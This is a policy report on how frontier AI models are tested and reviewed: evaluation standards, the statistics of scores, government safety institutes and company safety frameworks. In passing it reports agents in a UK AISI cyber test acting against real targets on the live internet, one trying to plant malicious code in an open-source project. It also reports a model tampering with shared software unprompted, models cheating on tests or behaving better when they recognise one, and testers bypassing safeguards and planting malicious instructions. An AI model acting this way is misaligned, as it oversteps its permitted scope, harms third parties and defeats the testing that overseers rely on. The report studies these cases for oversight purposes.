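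The International Network's guide is public and practical, but its scope is narrow. It leaves out uplift studies, attempts to defeat safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. For agents, it refers testers to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol by METR. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which a regulator would have to do to decide what score is too high. After the July escapes, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include confirming that agents are contained before they resume work.

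UK AISI's most widely used contribution is Inspect, free software that sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records what happened. It comes with many public benchmarks installed. Institutes that use Inspect can repeat each other's tests more easily, though they still have to agree on prompts, the number of attempts and tools. Members of the network have been looking for differences in these choices since November 2024, when they ran their first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1. UK AISI and CAISI have also written a joint paper on how to examine test records, which can show that a model cheated or misunderstood instructions even when its average score looks plausible.

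The third appendix of the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). Developers decide what level of risk they will accept and explain the choice to the AI Office, as the code does not set a pass mark.

More precise European standards have been delayed. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the date. The standards cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, so they would not settle how to test a frontier model. The delay is still a warning for anyone drafting a frontier law, because the EU postponed the duties the standards were meant to explain.

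China has gone furthest in setting a sample size and pass marks for a test. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for public generative AI services, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. A provider must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it should refuse. The standard mainly concerns the content of answers, including politically forbidden content, and does not test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

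### How much a score can prove

A model that solves 120 of the 200 tasks in the table scores 60 per cent. If those tasks are a random sample of the many that testers could have chosen, a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion p measured on n tasks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.07.

The model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent. The 65 per cent trigger falls inside that range, so the test cannot show whether the model is above or below it.

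About 370 tasks would narrow the margin to five points. But a model whose true rate was 60 per cent would still give an unclear result about half the time, because chance would often push its score a little higher. Testers would need roughly 750 tasks to get a clear result four times in five. At $100 of computing each, these would cost $75,000 to run, a small sum for a frontier developer. Writing 750 realistic tasks and checking that each one works would be much harder. The rule about keeping tasks back for the final score would add to this work, because testers would need more tasks. If they used 150 of their 200 tasks to adjust the prompts, the remaining 50 would give a margin of about 14 points.

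A standard therefore needs a rule for unclear results. A cautious rule would apply the duties whenever the top of the interval reaches the trigger, which would cover the model in the example. A lenient rule would apply them only when the whole interval is above the trigger. The lenient rule would reward developers for testing less, because a small test gives a wide interval. A model that solved 38 of 50 tasks, or 76 per cent, would escape the duties because its interval extends down to about 64 per cent, below the trigger. Under the cautious rule, a developer with a fairly safe model would have a reason to pay for more tasks. If legislators prefer the lenient rule, they should at least set a minimum number of tasks. China's 1,000 questions give a margin of about two points around its 90 per cent mark.

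The calculation also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider class of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 120 tasks and always fails the other 80. Its accuracy on this benchmark is 60 per cent, with no uncertainty, but the seven-point margin still applies to its accuracy on similar tasks. The wider class is what matters for a law about dangerous capabilities, since real attackers will not restrict themselves to the testers' 200 networks. Repeating each task helps when a model is inconsistent, but only adding more tasks can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

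NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, though it required extra assumptions. It also revealed differences that averages hide. For example, a group of models scored about 83 per cent on both of two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set they were more consistent when they repeated a question. This could matter to a regulator, because a model that breaks into some networks every time poses a different threat from one that occasionally breaks into any of them. But a company facing expensive duties could challenge the method's assumptions in court, so a standard should specify the method before anyone knows the results.

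### Why a named test ages quickly

The recent history of benchmarks is a strong argument against naming one in law, although doing so would spare legislators many of these choices. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has a skill, but it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. Tier 4 became saturated in about 14 months, while the FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds only every two years.

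Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to advertise their models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If a law had set its trigger at 85 per cent, a model that wrote correct code for every problem might have stayed below it. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed faults in 42 per cent of that benchmark's problems.

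Keeping the test questions secret reduces the risk that developers train on them, whether by accident or on purpose. For this reason, NIST's blind-testing programme withholds its data and Scale kept DualChem's questions private. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench's problems because they are public, while outsiders had less chance to check FrontierMath because Epoch keeps most of it private. An official test could limit both problems by letting a few independent experts inspect the secret questions and replacing part of the set each year.

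Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes amending the FRONTIER Act so that a model could qualify as a frontier model by scoring high on any of several tests, even if it used little compute. The Commerce Department would choose and update the tests. Congress would not have to pass a new law each time a benchmark became outdated, but Commerce would need to keep finding new ones and be able to justify the qualifying score for each.

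### Who should write the standard

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that NIST write standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point framework she released on 7 October. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would face closer review. The standards would have to deal with open-source models and change as risks evolve. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test for weapons risks, while outside groups could test for agents that deceive their operators. Independent auditors would also have to confirm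 before a model's release that its developer had met the standards, according to MeriTalk.

The framework contains no legislative text, and Cantwell has left the penalties to later negotiation. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the framework's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee again.

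The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, is also at an early stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and are still writing the text. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists planned federal safety requirements, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models, but does not specify which agency would set the standards.

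Supporters of government standards mainly argue that companies have a conflict of interest. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and other organisations asked for binding rules written by the government (ARI, 2026). They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. The argument is especially strong for test design, because a developer that chooses its own tasks, number of attempts and trigger can make almost any model look acceptable without falsifying a result.

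*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would go further and have several agencies agree within six months on hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents. The system would follow the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. A common scale would let a regulator say in advance what a given test result requires. But a developer has to infer a model's abilities from tests as uncertain as the one above, whereas a laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling. Six months also looks optimistic, given that NIST took about that long between the first and second drafts of AI 800-1.

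The FRONTIER Act would leave most technical choices to the private organisations that Commerce would license to assess the largest developers. King supports this because he expects technical criteria written into a statute to become outdated. He also thinks that competition would attract skilled people and that the threat of losing a licence would keep the organisations rigorous.

The risk that criteria will become outdated is a good reason to keep test details out of statutes, but a weaker objection to Cantwell's plan, which would let NIST revise them without a new law. Competition could also weaken testing, because developers would choose their own verifier and one with easier tests might win more business. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence for shoddy work, but would struggle to prove it without an agreed standard. King himself wants CAISI to supply common methods. If it did, the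 two approaches would differ less in who designs the tests than in whether developers and verifiers had to use them.

An agency can publish and correct voluntary guidance without waiting for Congress, but a developer can skip any test it expects to do badly on. Such guidance can still acquire legal weight indirectly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Cantwell herself backed the voluntary approach earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill by the Republican senator Todd Young that would have established CAISI in law and directed it to develop voluntary testing standards. The predecessor of the FRONTIER Act combined such standards with licensed verifiers, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

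Each of the three approaches needs a competent public body to write or at least approve the methods, and the United States has given its own, CAISI, little money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The predecessor of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

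## Testing models in government institutes

Neither CAISI nor its better-funded British counterpart can give developers orders, so their influence comes from finding problems that developers missed and would rather fix before release.

### From agreement to report

Testing before release starts with an agreement on who may use the model, how the institute will protect the developer's secrets and what it may publish. The institute usually sends its tasks to the model on the developer's servers, so the weights stay with the company. It also has to keep its test questions secret from the developer. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

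Testers ideally get both a version with reduced safeguards and the version the public will use. The public version often comes late because developers keep adjusting safeguards until release. A change in the last week can make the institute's findings out of date.

Testers have little time. The American review scheme of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, in which testers have to connect the model to their tools, adjust their prompts, run the tasks and read enough of the records to catch cheating. If they run out of time, they will probably underestimate the model.

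Government testers can draw on intelligence about real attackers and on weapons expertise that companies cannot hold. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. Results from classified tests are the hardest for a developer to act on, since the institute may be able to tell the developer that a model is dangerous but not exactly how it knows.

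The institute then gives its findings to the developer and may publish a summary, often after the model has been released. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, limit who can use the model or change nothing. NIST describes the product improvements that result from CAISI's agreements as voluntary.

### What the institutes can demand

The European AI Office is the only one of the bodies below with legal powers of its own over frontier developers.

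| Body | Since | Where it sits | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | Science ministry | Tests frontier models, builds testing software, funds research | None |
| CAISI (US) | 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models for national security risks, writes guidance | None |
| European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
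| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government IT agency | Writes guides to testing | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research, joint tests in several languages | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State electronics research institute | Research and testing | None of its own; a ministry enforces the national AI law |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Federal industry department | Funds and coordinates research | None |
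| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Network of universities and research bodies | Research on risks in India | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | Network of universities, laboratories and state institutes | Research, contact with foreign institutes | None; other agencies regulate |

Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a developer's documents leave doubts, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model's source code or to the model through an interface. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

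The AI Office has much less experience of testing. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff for its work on the whole AI Act, including lawyers and economists, and it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety evaluations. UK AISI said that year that it had more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a budget for UK AISI of about $80 million a year, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. The strongest legal powers and the most testing experience therefore belong to institutions in different jurisdictions.

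CAISI's mandate also differs from UK AISI's. The commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and its agreements are partly meant to show how American AI compares with foreign AI. Because CAISI is supposed to help the American industry compete, it may find it awkward to publish unfavorable findings about that industry's products.

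### The American record

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November, it and UK AISI published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. The American testers also bypassed the safeguards they tested in most cases. The institutes warned that limited time and resources restricted what they could find. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of the 40 challenges.

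After renaming the institute CAISI in 2025, the Trump administration renegotiated the agreements to fit its priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, but outsiders have seen the results of only a handful.

CAISI's most detailed public reports since it was renamed concern Chinese models, which the administration's AI Action Plan had asked it to evaluate. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to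 obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Later that year CAISI published a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These reports are useful to anyone choosing a model. CAISI could write them without the developers' cooperation because the models' weights were public. But they leave the public with detailed criticism of foreign competitors and very little about the unreleased American models that CAISI sees under its agreements.

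The institute became less open and less stable in 2026. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October Scale AI, rather than CAISI, published the results of DualChem, a chemistry benchmark the two had worked on together. Models usually answered questions even when they had identified that the answers could be used for harm, FedScoop reported.

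By then the institute had its third name, in line with the administration's wider adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. A change in oversight matters more than the new name. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

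### Reviews under the June 2026 order

The June order responded to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as to Mythos, according to Mondaq. An early version gave the government 90 days to review a model. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and Trump privately signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

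The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a classified benchmark of cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

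The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so the scheme would miss a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. It would also miss an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the 30 days are tied to sharing the model outside the company.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models pass it, since no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres with long-term federal contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not need AI developers' money. But they depend on the defence agencies whose judgments they would check, so they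 would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

The White House planned a meeting with companies in August to discuss the finished scheme, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. CBS News reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra and had called the process "productive". Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the review led to changes in Astra.

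### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos

UK AISI publishes more, and its cyber tests are the clearest public example of what an institute can contribute. It tests single skills with capture-the-flag challenges and whole attacks with "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

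In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve a year earlier. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network.

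The institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, it was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The ranges were easier to attack than real networks because they had no defenders, lacked common security software and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also told the model to attack and given it a way into the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

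Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This argument is a fair reply to the most alarming claims about Mythos, but it does not undermine UK AISI's finding. A second model with similar skills would let more people carry out such attacks, and many companies have weakly defended networks. Attackers may also take months to start using a new tool.

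### What ten attempts can show

Three successes prove that Mythos Preview can do the whole attack, provided that the records show no cheating. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. The exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate, a calculation suited to so few attempts, runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. At the lower rate, three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper rate, three or fewer would be equally rare. For the newer version, which succeeded six times, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

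These intervals overlap considerably, so the doubling from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. The two versions together succeeded nine times in 20 attempts, and if chance alone had divided those successes between them, a gap of at least three would have appeared 37 per cent of the time. Cooling Tower provides stronger evidence of real progress, because the newer version completed it three times and its predecessor never had. Average steps completed are also more informative than full successes, because they count partial progress.

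Testers would need about 42 attempts per model to have a four-in-five chance of clearly distinguishing a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 60 per cent. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is up to 4.2 billion tokens per model for a single range. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that would help testers use those tokens better. According to an AISI summary, it keeps running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

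If Mythos Preview's success rate were at the bottom of the interval, about 7 per cent, an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures would not show that a model is safe, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than the institute did.

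### Models that the institutes do not get

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model.

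There is a reasonable security argument for this order, since a new model may reveal flaws in American networks that the government would like to fix before more people can use the model. But UK AISI has tested such models more openly than any American body, and a delay could leave it little or no time to test them before release. Its access now depends on the US government as well as the companies.

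UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government said it was working closely with the United States and the developers. Even if both statements are true, the institute could miss particular models, which would matter most if one of them had a new dangerous ability.

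An official body can avoid the problem by testing products that are already public. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

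The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put together the plans, which GAO judged largely viable. The exercise had no comparison group, so it does not measure how much the models added. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. Still, the developers could not choose what GAO saw, and GAO tested the safeguards that ordinary users face. But it tested the models after their release, when anyone who wanted to misuse them already had access.

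### Whether one country's test can count in another

A developer that releases a model worldwide could face separate tests by US, UK and EU authorities. Test recognition would let one authority accept another's results, as countries often do with laboratory tests of machinery. No such arrangement exists for frontier models. The closest equivalent is joint testing, such as the US-UK tests of 2024 and the exercises of the International Network of testing bodies.

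OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for common standards that would let audits count in several jurisdictions. It also proposes that US agencies use only frontier systems that have passed through "a recognized safety evaluation", but does not specify whose evaluations would qualify.

The American benchmark is a poor basis for recognition because its method is classified. British results are easier to accept, since UK AISI publishes its test designs and many of its numbers. Even then, an authority would need to know which version of a model an institute had tested and with which safeguards. The two versions of Mythos were about a month apart, and the newer one could finish a range that the older one could not. The authority would therefore also need a rule for when a model update requires a new test.

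Authorities that rely on one institute's tests also risk repeating its mistakes. If the institute fails to bring out a model's dangerous ability, none of them will catch the error. Accepting another institute's results makes most sense for routine parts of a test, such as standard benchmarks, and least sense for attempts to defeat safeguards, where a second team may find what the first one missed.

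### When a test causes the incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. Agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. OpenAI had disclosed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face four days before that.

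The evaluation consisted of 122 runs by seven models on two cyber challenges. In ten runs (about 8 per cent), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block misuse. UK AISI said that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

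The institute made both choices because an agent held back by filters or cut off from the internet may fail at a task that a real attacker would find easy. But together they left the institute relying on the agents to stay within the task. This is more dangerous with more skilled models, which are also the most important to test.

The institute could not tell to what extent the model knew its targets were real. The reverse problem occurs when a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and compare behaviour across different settings, but more realistic tasks can bring the model into more contact with real systems. A detailed simulation of the internet is safer, but it costs more to build and a capable model may still recognise it as a simulation.

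UK AISI published an incident report in August and an update on 1 October describing its security changes and the work that remained. In September it published results from a simulation of a similar attack, in which an agent tampers with software that other organisations use. It found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to do this without being asked. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters, so the rates would probably be lower for the public product.

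### Whether a government test has changed a release

The best-documented effects are repairs to safeguards and security. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that the two institutes had found a general method of defeating its safeguards, and that it had restructured those safeguards in response.

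These were real improvements, and developers had good commercial reasons to make them. There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when UK AISI published its results, and the US government's June action against Claude Fable 5 relied on export controls. UK AISI published its simulated-attack results for Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Most American reviews are secret, so one could have changed a release without the public knowing.

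OpenAI has proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so a company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so publicly. The June order does not require this.

The plan would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI wants Congress to establish CAISI in law, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. It also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation, after which a developer could release the model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished. This would stop an understaffed office from holding up products indefinitely. But on $10 million a year CAISI might often miss the deadline, and the most complicated models would be the most likely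 to reach the public without a completed test.

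## Reviewing a company's safety decisions

Even a thorough government test shows only what a model can do. The developer still decides whether the result is acceptable and what to do about it. Reformers want outsiders to examine those decisions, but they disagree about who the reviewers should be, how much of the company's records reviewers should see, and whether reviewers should judge the company's rules or only check that it follows them.

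### What there is to review

A reviewer can examine a developer's safety framework, its finding on whether a model has reached a danger level, and its decision to train the model further, let staff use it or release it. Suppose a company's framework defines a model as dangerous once it gives novices "substantial" help in making a biological weapon, and commits the company to then restricting access to the weights and filtering the model's answers. In the company's uplift study of a new model, novices with the model complete 30 per cent of the steps, while novices with only a search engine complete 22 per cent. Someone has to decide whether a difference of eight percentage points is substantial help. If they decide it is not, the company can release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

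A company's safety decision can go wrong in several ways. The framework's danger level may be too high, or the safeguards too weak for a model that reaches it. Testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Managers may have read an ambiguous result in the way that suited a launch date. Anyone can spot a badly chosen danger level by reading the framework, but a reviewer needs the test records to detect weak testing and internal messages to see how managers reached their decision.

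Some important decisions are not about releasing a model. For example, OpenAI decided to run hacking tests, with weakened safeguards, on the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and promised in it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on roadmaps for safety work and on risk reports.

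The argument for the change is serious. If one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the rivals may reach the same abilities a few months later with worse safeguards, so the pause would put the developer at a great disadvantage and protect people only briefly. But a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the developer, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without anyone else's consent.

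No law prevented Anthropic from dropping the promise. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor checking Anthropic's compliance that spring would have used the new text, so could not have counted the missing promise as a breach.

Critics of self-regulation object to this freedom. In a statement her office published in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies' systems. She wants a law under which public safety "never depends on a company's promise".

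### Who would see what

The table compares the main forms of review as they stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Status | Who sees what | When | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The public sees frameworks and model reports, with redactions; the state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Model report at release; framework reviewed yearly | The attorney general can sue |
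| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | The attorney general can sue |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office sees the framework and a detailed report on each model | Normally by release | The AI Office can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | An independent auditor examines the developer | Yearly | Developers must have the audit |
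| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026, since replaced by the FRONTIER Act | A licensed auditor sees records, staff and systems | Every six months | Government can fine developers that do not comply |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | Bill | An auditor checks compliance; the public sees a redacted report | Yearly | Government can fine developers that do not comply |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | Bill | A licensed verifier sees unredacted records | At any time, with reports every six months | The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary |
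| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the company | Before internal use and before release | The commerce secretary can block a release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor and a board committee see how safety controls are working | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None |

### Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased weights and responds to safety incidents. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on a new model. The state privately receives incident reports and summaries of the developer's findings about the risks of using its models internally.

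Publication lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its rules, but they still can't tell whether a company did what it claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the act, as conceding that it "does a little, not enough".

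If enforcement depends on tips, employees who give them need protection. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but CSIS found no such protection in New York's act, which otherwise requires much the same documents. New York requires faster reports of most incidents, within 72 hours instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

The phrase most often attached to this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report supported evaluations by independent experts, but legislators dropped the duty to use outside assessors from SB 53. As a result, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verification.

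Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law a year after it passed in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They found that dangers that were hypothetical in 2025 had since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. They still defend the law's approach. They think it makes sense to start with a law that produces evidence, because a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early and leave people exposed if it waits.

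The study also lists much that California still has to do, however. The state has to build the capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Officials also have to decide how detailed a framework must be and how to separate urgent incident reports from trivial ones. The study's summary gives no figures on how many developers complied or how often their claims were accurate, so it is better evidence for the law's design than for its results.

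### Reports to the European AI Office

The EU's Code of Practice gives a regulator a closer view of the company's reasoning. A developer that signs the code sends the AI Office its framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a report on that model. In the report, the developer has to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company had a say. The public gets at most a summary of these documents.

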